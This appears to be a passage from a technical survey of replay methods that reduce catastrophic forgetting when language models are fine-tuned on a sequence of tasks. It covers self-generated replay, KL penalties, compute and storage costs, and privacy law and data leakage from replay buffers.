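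Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that replaying examples from past tasks is unnecessary because preserving general ability also preserves the tasks. Their LoRA results only partly support this. Using general passages raised the task average by about 2 points but left it about 5 points below joint training, and they did not compare this with replaying past-task examples. In Hazard and colleagues' fifteen-task runs, replaying past-task examples brought a different model to within a few points of joint training, which suggests that a developer who still has the old examples should use them.

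### Text that the model writes itself

A language model can also produce its own replay data. LAMOL, a 2020 method, trained GPT-2 to write examples of each task when given that task's special token. Before training on a new task, LAMOL used the model to generate examples of the old tasks and mixed them into the new data.

Chen and Zeng (2025), in *Prototype Conditioned Generative Replay for Continual Learning in NLP*, argue that a single token or prompt carries too little information to reproduce the variety of the original data, and that some of the generated examples blur the boundaries between tasks. For each old task, their method stores the mean and standard deviation of the model's internal representations of the task's examples. To generate an example of an old task, it draws a random point from the distribution these define and decodes it into text. It also adjusts the stored statistics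 after each task, because the representations drift as the model trains.

They tested this on GPT-2 with one generated example for every five new ones, over four orders of twelve tasks. When the tasks were dissimilar, the average final score was 12.9 without replay, 44.6 with LAMOL's task tokens, 59.5 with their method and 71.0 with joint training. When the tasks were similar, the scores were 8.4, 37.8, 46.1 and 49.7, in the same order. Greater variety probably wasn't the only reason for the improvement over LAMOL, since their method also trains the model to match its own earlier predictions.

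*Forgetting in Language Models*, by Marek and colleagues, uses a much simpler procedure. Before fine-tuning, the researchers freeze a copy of the model and give it only the token that marks the start of a text. The copy picks one word after another at random, according to its own probabilities, until the text reaches a fixed length. Texts generated this way are a random sample of what the model has learned to write. In models that the researchers pretrained themselves, the start token also identified the collection that the text should imitate.

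It is less obvious that instruction-tuned models can generate their own replay data. Developers often train them only on the assistant's side of conversations, so they may be poor at generating users' questions, and nobody has a set of prompts that covers everything a model has learned. Marek and colleagues found that prompting with only the start token still worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The first three samples resembled pretraining text, beginning like the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python script.

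### Why next-word training on a model's own text acts as a KL penalty

Marek and colleagues put the original model first in the KL formula, which reverses the order that Riemer and colleagues used. Write p_old(x) for the probability that the frozen copy gives to a text x, and p_new(x) for the probability under the model in training. Then

KL(old, new) = [sum over x of p_old(x) × log p_old(x)] − [sum over x of p_old(x) × log p_new(x)]

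The first sum involves only the frozen copy, so training cannot change it. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the new model's average next-word loss on texts sampled from the frozen copy. Lowering this loss therefore lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

In the yes/no example, the frozen copy gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1. If the new model gives each word a probability of 0.5, its average loss on the frozen copy's samples is 0.693. The first sum equals −0.325, so the KL divergence is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. This differs from the 0.51 above because the two distributions are in the reverse order. If the new model returns to 0.9 and 0.1, its average loss falls to 0.325 and the divergence falls to zero.

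The next-word loss on sampled text and the KL penalty match only on average over many samples. A sampled text contains one word at each position, sometimes an unlikely one, while the KL penalty compares the probabilities of all possible words. Next-word training is therefore noisier, and Marek and colleagues found that it performed slightly worse.

They first tested self-generated replay on a model with 2 million weights, which learned to add, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one after another. Without replay, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. When it replayed examples sampled from a frozen copy of itself before each new task, it forgot nothing.

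A more realistic test used a model with 205 million parameters, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With a KL penalty, replaying the model's own samples reduced forgetting as much as replaying real pretraining text. LoRA without replay learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Each method was run only once, and the weight on the replay loss was high (λ = 10).

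### Models with no room left

Self-generated replay cannot help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained two models of that size on English and Spanish text. The first was trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute. The second was trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, about 100 billion in all.

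Both models then trained on Spanish, with a KL penalty computed on samples they had generated themselves. The first model improved its Spanish without losing English. The second could improve its Spanish only by losing English, and adjusting the penalty changed the balance between the two languages but did not remove the trade-off.

In a wider comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each model until it reached a target loss on Spanish or completed 100 epochs. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a great deal. With a strong penalty, small and heavily trained models never reached it.

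This may affect developers who fine-tune small open models, since companies often train these on far more than the recipe's 20 tokens per weight so that they are cheap to run. Marek and colleagues mention models trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. But a larger experiment in the same paper found that replay reduced forgetting much more than extra model size did, so replay is still worth using on a full model, though some loss can be expected. The capacity experiments trained all the weights. An adapter adds only a few weights, and whether these provide enough fresh capacity remains untested.

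### Replaying the model's own answers to old questions

Samples from a bare start token resemble pretraining text, not support tickets or meeting summaries. If the developer still has the questions from an old task, the model can write new answers to them. On-Policy Replay, the method of Chen and colleagues, takes these steps after each task:

1. The model answers every stored question from all earlier tasks, without seeing the original answers. It samples at a very low temperature, so it nearly always picks its most probable words.
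2. A scoring rule rates each answer. One version uses the task's own measure of success, such as whether the chosen option is correct, which still requires the original answers. The other uses the average log probability that the model gave to its own words, so it needs no original answers.
3. The highest-scoring pairs of question and answer go into the buffer, with an equal quota for each earlier task.
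4. The next task's training mixes the buffer with the new data and uses the ordinary next-word loss.

In the running example, the model would answer all 20,000 old questions after the fourth task and keep the best 100 answers from each task to fill the 400 slots.

The model already gives its own answers a high probability, so replaying them produces small gradients at first. The gradients grow only when the model drifts away from those answers. This is the opposite of surprise selection. Chen and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that one small step on such examples changes the model's answers to old questions only slightly. Their bound covers the replayed part of each batch, but not the step that comes from the new data.

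The experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used a 1% budget and the eight TRACE tasks. As with the replay baseline discussed earlier, some published averages do not match the paper's per-task scores, so the table gives both.

| Replay at a 1% budget | Backward transfer, published | Backward transfer, from per-task scores | Final accuracy, published | Final accuracy, from per-task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
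| None | −13.93 | −11.3 | 55.0 | 57.7 |
| Stored answers | −4.27 | −3.7 | 62.6 | 65.5 |
| Model's own answers, scored by task measure | −2.29 | −3.0 | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| Model's own answers, scored by confidence | −2.08 | −2.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |

According to the published figures, replacing the stored answers with the model's own, scored by the task measure, cuts forgetting by 46%. Based on the per-task scores, the cut is about 20%, and final accuracy rises by 0.6 points instead of the published 2.9. The confidence version is slightly less accurate than plain replay. On the other two models that Chen and colleagues tested, the accuracy gain from the task-measure version works out to 2.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. The method probably reduces forgetting a little, but the evidence that it makes the final model better is weak.

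The comparison may understate the method's advantage. The paper's descriptions imply that by the eighth task, the method's buffer held 50 examples and the baseline's held 350. If so, replaying the model's own answers did slightly better with one seventh as many examples.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the best-scoring answers with the worst-scoring ones from the same batch, this time with a 10% budget. Backward transfer fell from −0.65 to −3.47, well below the −1.37 of plain replay. In the abstract, they cite this as proof that the benefit depends on the model having written the answers and is not explained by quality alone. But the model wrote both sets and only the quality differed, so the result shows the effect of quality. It better supports their conclusion in the body of the paper, that the filter is decisive.

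The filter also changes which questions the model trains on. In a multiple-choice task, an answer scored as correct is usually the same letter as the stored answer, so the method differs from ordinary replay mainly in selecting questions the model already gets right. Replaying the stored answers to those same questions as a control would show how much the model's own wording adds.

The confidence score is also flawed because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. On one set of arithmetic problems, the version using confidence scores finished at 59.6%, compared with 65.0% for the version using stored answers.

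Chen and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, not adapters. The method could also be used with LoRA, but its benefit there has not been measured. The method also solves only part of the missing-data problem, because it still requires the old questions. These are often as sensitive as the answers, and the model's own answers can repeat private details from its training data.

### Does next-word training on stand-in text help or hurt?

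Marek and colleagues also tested stand-in text, and their result conflicts with that of Riemer and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Because Meta has not published Llama's training data, they used pretraining data from OLMo 3, a fully open model. Next-word training on this text made the model forget more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but a KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting.

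| | Riemer and colleagues | Marek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 14 billion weights | Llama-3.2, about 1 billion weights |
| What trained | Rank-32 adapters | All weights |
| New data | 1,000 examples per task | About 200,000 examples |
| Stand-in text | Open web pages | OLMo 3 pretraining data |
| Tests of general ability | Six, including coding and instruction following | Three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science |
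| Next-word training on stand-in text | Loss fell from 15.4 to 5.4 points | More forgetting than with no replay |
| With a KL penalty | Almost no forgetting at β = 0.01 | Almost no forgetting |

Marek and colleagues suggest that OLMo's text comes from a different distribution, which the model then has to learn. The loss functions support this explanation. Next-word loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the stand-in text, so unfamiliar text produces a gradient from the first step that pulls the model away from its original predictions. A KL penalty is lowest when the predictions match the original model's, so it has no gradient at the start of training.

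But the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because the same argument applies to the web pages that Riemer and colleagues used and to the SlimPajama passages in GeRe, and both helped.

The amount of stand-in text probably explains much of the difference. Riemer and colleagues had 1,000 passages at the 1:1 ratio, and GeRe reused a single set of 1,000, which limits how much a model can learn about a new distribution. Marek and colleagues normally used one replayed sequence for every four new ones. If they kept that ratio here, one epoch included about 50,000 stand-in sequences, which starts to resemble further pretraining on someone else's data.

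How much performance replay has to recover also matters. Fine-tuning lowered the scores of Riemer's models by 15 points, so even imperfect text could help. Part of that drop was on tests of instruction following and coding, where a model can fail because it has picked up the wrong style of answer. Varied text may easily reverse such failures, as the work on fast and slow forgetting would suggest. Marek's multiple-choice tests mostly measure factual knowledge, and its loss may be harder to reverse with text the model has never seen.

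Giving Riemer's adapters 50,000 stand-in passages, or Marek's model only 1,000, would settle the question, but neither group ran that experiment. The practical choice is easier because a KL penalty on stand-in text worked in both studies. A developer who has to use the plain next-word loss should use only a small amount of text and compare the model's general ability with that of a run without replay.

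### Are a model's own samples varied enough?

Riemer and colleagues also tried generating replay text from the model itself and found it too uniform to make a meaningful difference, whereas Marek and colleagues found such text as good as real data. The first claim deserves less weight because it is a remark in a discussion of related work, with no figures and no description of how the researchers generated the text. But it fits what Chen and Zeng say about samples from a single prompt, and the two findings could both be true in several ways.

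The sampling method is the most likely explanation. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each word with the probability it assigns to that word. If two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, it picks the first twice as often. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio becomes 2 to the power of 10, or about 1,000 to 1, and repeated attempts produce nearly the same text. Marek and colleagues sampled at 1, while Chen and colleagues sampled at 0.1 but got variety from thousands of different questions. A developer who asks a chat model for "an example of your training data" at a low temperature gets variety from neither the sampling nor the questions.

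A KL penalty can also extract more from a narrow set of texts than next-word training can, because it uses the probabilities of every possible word at each position.

Finally, the two groups tested for different things. Marek and colleagues measured general knowledge, while Riemer's six benchmarks included instruction following. Text sampled from a start token looks like web pages and scripts and contains few instructions, so replaying it helps retain general knowledge but would do less to protect instruction following. A developer who wants to preserve chat behaviour should therefore also generate answers to real or public chat prompts.

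### Mixed replay in a 120-billion-weight model

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a model built this way. Jupiter-N starts from Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's 120-billion-weight model. Drayson's company, Locai Labs, trained a rank-16 adapter to teach it Welsh, British social norms and the use of a computer terminal. Nvidia published the original training data, so Locai Labs could combine real and generated replay.

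The mixture of about 116,000 examples included three kinds of replay:

- 15,000 instruction-following conversations from Nemotron's original fine-tuning data
- 8,200 answers that the unmodified model wrote to public chat prompts, with and without written reasoning
- about 2,000 longer reasoning examples that it also wrote

Together these make up 22% of the examples, close to the 1:4 ratio that suits the running example. They make up less than 10% of the data by length, because the terminal sessions average about 20,000 tokens. However, training used sequences of only 2,048 tokens.

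Jupiter-N scored 94.0% on school mathematics, against 93.6% for the original model, and matched it at 90.2% on IFEval with reasoning switched on. It also improved at the new skills. Its accuracy on a Welsh science test rose from 54% to 72%, though the test has only 50 questions. The results show that a model can keep its abilities when 22% of the mixture is replay, but the company did not train a version of the large model without replay, so it is unclear whether replay was the reason.

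Drayson compared versions of a smaller model, with 4 billion weights. IFEval fell from 88.7% to 86.1% after training without generated replay, and adding replay brought it back to 88.2%, a gain of about 11 of the test's 541 prompts. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay, and replay did not help (81.1%). Other training settings also changed between the runs, and the report warns against reading them as controlled comparisons. Because generated replay had not fully restored instruction following, Drayson added the original conversations to the final mixture.

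### Generated data in Google's sleep framework

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives generated text a permanent role in training. The model alternates between a "wake" phase, when it takes in new information, and a "sleep" phase, when it receives little or no new input and trains on what it already has. Google Research's *The sleep framework* (2026) presents this as a way for deployed models to absorb new facts without forgetting old ones.

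The sleep phase has two stages, and both use generated data. The consolidation stage activates some unused weights and transfers knowledge into them from parts of the model that change more often. The smaller version of the model, without the new weights, generates text. The larger version is given only the beginning of that text and is rewarded for predicting the rest closely. This resembles self-generated replay because an earlier version of the model supplies the text that the later version must reproduce.

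In the "dreaming" stage, the model uses reinforcement learning to write its own practice material. This stage focuses on recently learned knowledge, so it is mainly meant to strengthen new learning rather than to rehearse old tasks.

Unlike replay with a shared adapter, the framework also gives the model more active weights at each sleep. This reduces interference even without replay, much as a fresh adapter for each task does, so the framework's results cannot be credited to the generated data alone.

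## What replay costs in compute

Replay lengthens training because the model has to process past examples as well as new ones. At the 1:4 ratio suggested for the running example, it adds about a quarter more work, much less than retraining on everything. But the increase can be much larger than the replay ratio, for instance when the past examples are much longer than the new ones or when the developer generates them first.

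### Counting the work

If a task has 5,000 new examples and the model trains on r past examples for each of them, one epoch covers 5,000 × (1 + r) examples. When all examples are equally long, replay multiplies the training work by

cost relative to no replay = 1 + r

This assumes the model still trains on all the new data. If past examples replace some of the new ones, an epoch takes the same compute as it would without replay, but at a 20% mixture fraction the model trains on only 4,000 of the 5,000 new examples.

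LoRA makes each example cheaper without changing this multiplier. Schulman counts the multiplications that one token requires in a weight matrix with n rows and n columns. The forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, takes n². The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes n² to carry the gradient back to earlier layers and another n² to work out how the matrix's own weights should change. Full fine-tuning therefore takes 3n². LoRA skips the last part because the matrix is frozen, and adds a little work for the adapter:

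LoRA cost = 2n² + 6nR, where R is the rank

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, that is 33.8 million multiplications instead of 50.3 million, or 67%. (The count leaves out the arithmetic of attention itself, which matters for long texts.)

By Schulman's count, if one forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, training on an example takes about 3 units with full fine-tuning and 2 with LoRA. LoRA with one past example for every two new ones therefore takes as much compute as full fine-tuning without replay. Riemer and colleagues estimate a lower figure for LoRA, little more than a single forward pass, because they treat the backward pass as needing almost no compute when the adapter is small. But the gradient must still pass back through the frozen matrices to reach the adapters in earlier layers, so Schulman's count is the better estimate.

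Adding replay examples usually adds optimizer steps, and the extra steps alone can change the result. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), training a rank-16 adapter on a 5,000-example task took 936 steps without replay and 1,032 with it. The study therefore included a control trained for 1,032 steps without replay. Many comparisons of replay with plain fine-tuning lack such a control.

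### Tokens, not examples

A GPU's work depends on how many tokens it processes, so a more accurate formula is

cost relative to no replay = 1 + r × (average length of past examples / average length of new examples)

The simple formula doesn't work for TRACE because its tasks differ too much in length. If the new task is arithmetic questions, which average 39 tokens, and the past examples are all meeting transcripts, which average 3,550, then replaying one past example for every four new ones makes training take about 24 times as much work as it would without replay. If the order is reversed, replay adds only 0.3%. Developers whose tasks differ this much in length should set the ratio in tokens or cap the length of past examples. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* capped past examples at 1,024 tokens, half the limit for its summarization task.

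Padding can increase the compute that replay uses. Many training scripts pad every example in a batch to the length of the longest one, so a single long transcript makes each short question in its batch take as much compute as the transcript. Grouping examples by length or packing several short ones into one sequence avoids this.

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, taught three small instruction-tuned models new facts from 9,600 short question-and-answer pairs. They also replayed 9,600 answers that each model had written to general instructions before training. The new answers averaged about 30 tokens and the replayed ones about 340, so replay increased the number of answer tokens each model processed about twelvefold. Because the loss was averaged within each answer, the long answers used most of the compute but did not dominate the gradient.

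The extra text was worth the added compute, since it cut the average drop on five general tests from 28.1 points to 2.4. Shorter past examples would have used fewer tokens but would probably have protected the models less. Without replay, the models' typical response to an instruction-following prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, and the models that shortened their answers most tended to lose the most accuracy.

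### The price of a KL penalty

A KL penalty requires running the earlier model on the same text as the model in training. This takes only a forward pass, which adds 1 unit of compute per example.

With full fine-tuning, the earlier model is a second set of weights, which takes up another 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. With LoRA, the two versions share the frozen weights, so the developer stores at most one extra adapter.

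The table gives the cost of one epoch on the fifth task in the running example, with LoRA and examples of equal length.

| Training on the fifth task | Units per epoch | Relative to no replay |
|---|---|---|
| New examples only | 10,000 | 1 |
| Replay at 1:4 | 12,500 | 1.25 |
| Replay at 1:4, KL penalty on past examples | 13,750 | 1.375 |
| No replay, KL penalty on new examples | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| Replay at 1:4, KL penalty on all examples | 18,750 | 1.875 |
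| Retraining on all five tasks | 50,000 | 5 |

Riemer and colleagues also estimate that the penalty multiplies compute by 1.5, but suggest that LoRA allows both forward passes with little overhead. LoRA saves the memory but probably not much of the arithmetic, because once the first adapter changes a layer's output, every later layer receives different inputs in the two passes and has to run twice.

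Measured times are in the same range. *From Weights to Features* (2026) timed several methods on one GPU with the same model, data and LoRA settings. Plain training took 1.70 seconds per step. A method that ran an extra forward pass over four stored sequences took 2.26 seconds, 1.3 times as long. Another method, which matched the old model's internal values much more densely, took 3.8 times as long as plain training.

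Methods that avoid replay also add overhead. In the same test, penalties on changes to important weights added only about 5% to 12% to each step, but they needed roughly 7 gigabytes of extra memory at rank 256. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) compared three more elaborate methods that need no past examples, which took on average 2.0 to 3.2 times as long as plain LoRA. Replay at 1:4 is faster than all three.

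### The bill over a long sequence

The difference in compute between replay and retraining grows as tasks accumulate. The table shows the total compute after a given number of equal-sized tasks, where 1 is the compute needed to train on one task alone. The third row is for replaying a fixed number of examples from each earlier task, about 312, which matches the 1:4 ratio at the fifth task.

| Policy | Total after T tasks | 5 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
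|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | T | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Replay at a fixed 1:4 | T + (T − 1)/4 | 6 | 24.8 | 62.3 |
| Constant replay per earlier task | T + T(T − 1)/32 | 5.6 | 31.9 | 126.6 |
| Retraining on all tasks so far | T(T + 1)/2 | 15 | 210 | 1,275 |

Replaying one old example for every four new ones adds a quarter to the compute per epoch, however many tasks there are, but by the fiftieth task each earlier one gets only about 25 examples per epoch. If each earlier task instead gets a fixed number of examples, total compute eventually grows with the square of the number of tasks, as it does with full retraining, though much more slowly. At the fiftieth task, an epoch then takes about four times as much compute as one without replay. A reasonable compromise is to start at 1:4 and raise the ratio only when accuracy on old tasks falls.

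The last row assumes that users need an updated model after every task. If they can wait until all five tasks have arrived, the developer can train on them together once. This takes 5 units of compute, which is less than replay, and avoids the forgetting caused by sequential training. A developer who receives a new task every week but releases a model every month should therefore probably train on four tasks at a time and replay only the tasks from earlier months.

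### Choosing examples on a fixed compute budget

Rules for selecting past examples add compute, because the model usually has to process an example to score it. Surprise selection scores each task's data once. Under LoRA, that takes as much compute as half an epoch of training, or about 10% extra if the model trains for five epochs. The MSSR method of Lu and colleagues adds less because it reuses losses that training already computes. It took 3% to 5% longer than replay at fixed intervals and used 4% to 6% more memory. Replay that starts whenever accuracy on old tasks drops takes considerably more compute, because it requires testing the model repeatedly.

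Scoring at every step uses the most compute. Most earlier work limits how many past examples a developer may store, even though storage is cheap. In *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*, Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the resource to limit. They allowed access to all the old data and fixed the total compute, including any used to choose examples.

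They count a forward pass as a third of the compute needed to train on an example, which matches Schulman's figure for full fine-tuning. Suppose the budget covers training on 1,250 past examples, all chosen at random. With the same budget, a rule that scores candidates and keeps the better half can train on only 750, because scoring 1,500 candidates takes as much compute as training on the other 500. Under LoRA, a forward pass takes half the compute of training on an example, so the same rule could train on only 625. Those examples would have to be twice as useful as random ones for the rule to match random choice.

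Their own method, mix-cd, gets its scores for free. It looks for what they call collateral damage, meaning past examples that the old model got right and the current one gets wrong. It works as follows:

1. Divide the old data into groups, for instance by task, label or language.
2. Replay a batch of past examples, and use the predictions from that training step to count how many in each group the model now gets wrong.
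3. Draw the next past examples more often from the groups with the highest share of damage.

In the running example, the groups could be the four old tasks. If the model has started getting half of the replayed meeting summaries wrong but only a tenth of the support tickets, each summary becomes five times as likely as each ticket to appear in the next batch. The method requires the old model's results on the old data, which a developer can save during the earlier training. For tasks without a single right answer, an example counts as damaged when its loss rises above a threshold.

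Bai and colleagues tested mix-cd on text classification, question answering and adding Danish to a translation model. In all three, it balanced old and new performance better than random choice at equal compute. Rules that scored candidates during training did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse. Rules that picked a fixed set in advance did worst, because they could not account for what the new task would damage. The models were older and smaller, and mix-cd has had no comparable test on large models with LoRA. But trying it takes almost no extra compute, and if the groups are uninformative, the method becomes random replay.

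### The cost of generating answers

Self-generated replay needs a sampling run before training. In Chen and colleagues' On-Policy Replay method, the model answers every old question again before each new task, which adds up to 140,000 answers of up to 512 tokens each over the eight TRACE tasks.

Processing a question and writing its answer takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass over the same text, so the 20,000 answers in the running example would take about 20,000 units of compute. Replay at 1:4 over five epochs takes 12,500 units, so generating the examples would take more compute than training on them. Generation may also be slower than a forward pass with the same amount of arithmetic, because the model writes one token at a time. Answering a random tenth of the old questions would take only 2,000 units and still leave five candidates for each place in the buffer. In *InstructReplay*,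 by contrast, the model answered its general instructions only once, before training.

### Replaying after the task instead of during it

Hickok proposes replaying few past examples while the model learns a new task, then adding a consolidation phase in which it trains only on past examples. The total amount of replay, as a share of what a constant 1:1 ratio would use, is

total replay = r + c × (1 − r)

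where r is the ratio during the task and c is the fraction of the saved examples that the consolidation phase uses. With r = 0.25 and c = 0.27, the total is 45%.

The table shows final accuracy for the image classifier described earlier, when only the 120 new classes counted.

| Total replay, compared with a constant 1:1 | Ordinary replay | With consolidation (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
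| 55% | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| 100% | 73.8% | 76.1% |

With consolidation, replaying 45% as many examples was enough to beat the 73.8% result of ordinary 1:1 replay. Hickok bases the claim of up to 55% fewer replayed examples on this. Averaging the model's weights from before and after each task lowered the amount needed to 35%.

The saving in total training compute is smaller, because the new examples still take the same amount. Cutting 1:1 replay to 45% reduces the total from 2 to 1.45 times the compute of training without replay, a saving of 27%. A developer who already replays at 1:4 uses only 1.25 times, so switching to this recipe would take 16% more compute. Consolidation was about 3 points more accurate than Hickok's own result at 1:4.

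Consolidation also did better than ordinary replay with the same number of past examples, which is the more useful finding for the running example. The developer could replay at 1:10 during the five epochs, which uses 2,500 past examples, and use the remaining 3,750 of the 1:4 budget for consolidation afterwards. When the model also had to retain its pretraining classes, Hickok trained a new LoRA adapter for the consolidation phase and merged it, so the procedure works with adapters. The phase can also run at night, when GPUs are idle, or once after several tasks.

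Nobody has yet shown that consolidation works for language models, and Feng and colleagues' poor results with late replay suggest that it may not. It depends on the model being able to recover afterwards, which is plausible if early forgetting mostly suppresses behaviour without erasing the knowledge behind it. Including some examples of the newest task in the consolidation phase would be a sensible precaution.

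### Paying for replay with a higher learning rate

Replay can also reduce the number of training steps. A low learning rate limits forgetting, but the model then needs more steps to learn the new task. Marek and colleagues measured this in models with 6 million weights, pretrained on English and then fine-tuned on Spanish to a fixed loss. At low rates, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps. Below a certain rate, lowering it further did not reduce forgetting.

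Replaying past examples let the models train at a high learning rate and reach the target much sooner, without the forgetting that such a rate normally causes. To keep the compute per step low, the researchers put new and past text in the same batch and used the plain next-word loss, with no KL penalty.

With one replayed example for every four new ones, each epoch takes 1.25 times as much compute, so replay reduces total compute if it lets the developer raise the learning rate by more than 25% and shorten training in proportion. Doubling the learning rate would bring the total down to 0.625 times that of the slower run without replay. The developer saves compute only by stopping at a target loss, because training for a fixed number of epochs takes 25% more compute with replay whatever the learning rate.

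The GeRe models collapsed at high learning rates, which shows that replay can compensate only up to a point. Marek and colleagues trained all the weights of very small models on a single new task, so their results may not carry over to a developer using LoRA on a large model, who should raise the learning rate in small steps and test the model on the old tasks after each increase.

### What storage adds

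Storing past examples costs almost nothing compared with renting GPUs. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) note in *Forget Forgetting* that renting a machine with eight A100 GPUs can cost over $30 an hour, while storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month. If the 20,000 past examples in the running example average 1,000 tokens, they take up about 80 megabytes and cost about a fifth of a cent per month to store.

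A larger buffer increases compute only if the model trains on all of it. Cho and colleagues trained on the whole buffer, and their training time grew in proportion to its size. With large buffers, plain replay beat more sophisticated methods on an image-classification benchmark while using much less compute, but the model became worse at learning new classes because old data crowded out the new. With a fixed replay ratio, the developer can keep all the past data and still train on only 1,250 past examples per epoch.

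A developer who wants a KL penalty on a fixed buffer could compute the old model's probabilities once and save them, instead of repeating the forward pass in every epoch, but the saved probabilities take more space than text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the full probabilities for one 512-token example fill about 150 megabytes, so a buffer of 400 examples would need about 60 gigabytes. That much data is still easy to store, but loading the probabilities at every step is slow. Keeping only the 100 most likely tokens at each position would reduce the storage to about 0.3 megabytes per example and make the penalty slightly less exact.

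## Privacy, licensing and the keeping of old data

A replay buffer takes little space, but it is a lasting copy of raw text. The 400 examples in the running example could include support tickets with customers' names and email addresses, confidential meeting transcripts, or articles that the developer licensed for a single project. Replay requires the developer to keep some of a task's data for as long as the model must retain the old skill, instead of deleting it all once training on that task ends.

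### Rules that apply to a buffer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any buffer that contains information about identifiable people. Article 5 allows organizations to use only the personal data that their purpose requires (data minimization) and to keep it in identifiable form only while that purpose lasts (storage limitation). Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent that the organization relied on. The organization normally has a month to respond to an erasure request. Article 9 sets stricter conditions for health data.

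The GDPR doesn't say how long a developer may keep a replay buffer. The developer could argue that preventing forgetting is a continuing purpose, and that keeping 100 tickets intrudes on privacy less than keeping 5,000. But the machine-learning researchers Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024) warn in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning* that keeping unprotected data across tasks for long periods can breach both principles, though their warning is not a legal ruling.

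In the United States, the HIPAA rules bind hospitals, health insurers and their contractors. They give patients no general right to deletion, but a contractor must return or destroy health records when its contract ends, if feasible. The rules stop applying to records once an organization removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names and email addresses, and has no reason to think that the rest could identify anyone. They also stop applying if an expert certifies that the risk of identifying someone is very small.

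Contracts can determine whether a developer may keep old data. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for a client must delete or return it when the service ends, as the client chooses. A developer who fine-tunes models for customers therefore cannot decide alone to keep their personal data for replay. Text licences can also limit replay. If a publisher licensed its articles for one model or one year, replaying them in later training may require a new agreement.

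### Deleting one record

Suppose a customer asks the developer to erase a support ticket that was among the first task's 5,000 examples. Deleting it from the buffer is easy, and by the fifth task it probably isn't there, because the buffer holds only 100 of those tickets. The developer also has to find the ticket in the original dataset and backups, along with any predictions saved for a KL penalty and any answer to the ticket that an earlier model wrote for self-generated replay. A buffer that stores only record numbers and fetches the text from the support system at training time avoids much of this search.

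Removing the ticket's effect from the adapter is much harder. The adapter trained on the ticket five times during the first task, once per epoch. If the ticket then stayed in the buffer, each later task added about 16 more passes. By the end of the fifth task, the adapter had trained on it more than 65 times, compared with five for a ticket that never entered the buffer.

The surest way to remove the ticket's influence is to retrain from a model that was not trained on it. Adapter files are small, so the developer can save a copy after every task. If the ticket came from the fourth task, the developer restarts from the copy saved after the third and repeats the fourth and fifth. At a 1:4 replay ratio, this takes 2.5 times the compute of training on one task without replay. If the ticket came from the first task, repeating all five takes 6 times that compute, compared with 5 times for joint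 training on all five tasks.

All of these options require the full training data for the repeated tasks. A developer who kept only 400 past examples, as storage limitation encourages, no longer has it. Keeping so little data protects most customers but makes exact deletion from the weights impossible for those who request it. Separate adapters reduce the problem because the developer can retrain or discard only the adapter trained on the ticket.

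Whether the law requires any of this depends partly on how easily personal data can be extracted from an adapter trained with replay. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant.

### How much a replayed adapter leaks

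Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Privacy*, tested whether a model leaks email addresses from its training data. They invented 96 users, each with an email address, and added the addresses to some of the answers in three tasks: replying in a dialogue, describing something from a list of attributes, and describing a table. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the tasks in turn with LoRA, then asked it for each user's address using prompts that were not in the training data. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted a leak if any answer contained the full address.

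| Method | Final task score (0 to 1) | Requests that revealed the full address |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.586 | 21.4% |
| O-LoRA (orthogonal adapters, no replay) | 0.669 | 28.0% |
| Replay | 0.694 | 59.8% |
| Replay, with noise added to the model's inputs | 0.702 | 85.0% |
| Replay, with addresses redacted | 0.684 | 0% |

Replay improved the model's performance on old tasks but nearly tripled the leak rate, because forgetting had incidentally protected users' data. O-LoRA, which stores no examples, also leaked more than plain sequential training, so storing no old examples does not by itself make a model private. Adding noise without a formal privacy guarantee made the leakage worse.

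This experiment probably overstates the risk to a typical support ticket. Each address appeared 18 times in every task, so even without replay the model had just seen all of them during the last task. A ticket that occurs once should leak less. Wen and colleagues also compared replay only with no replay and did not test different buffer sizes.

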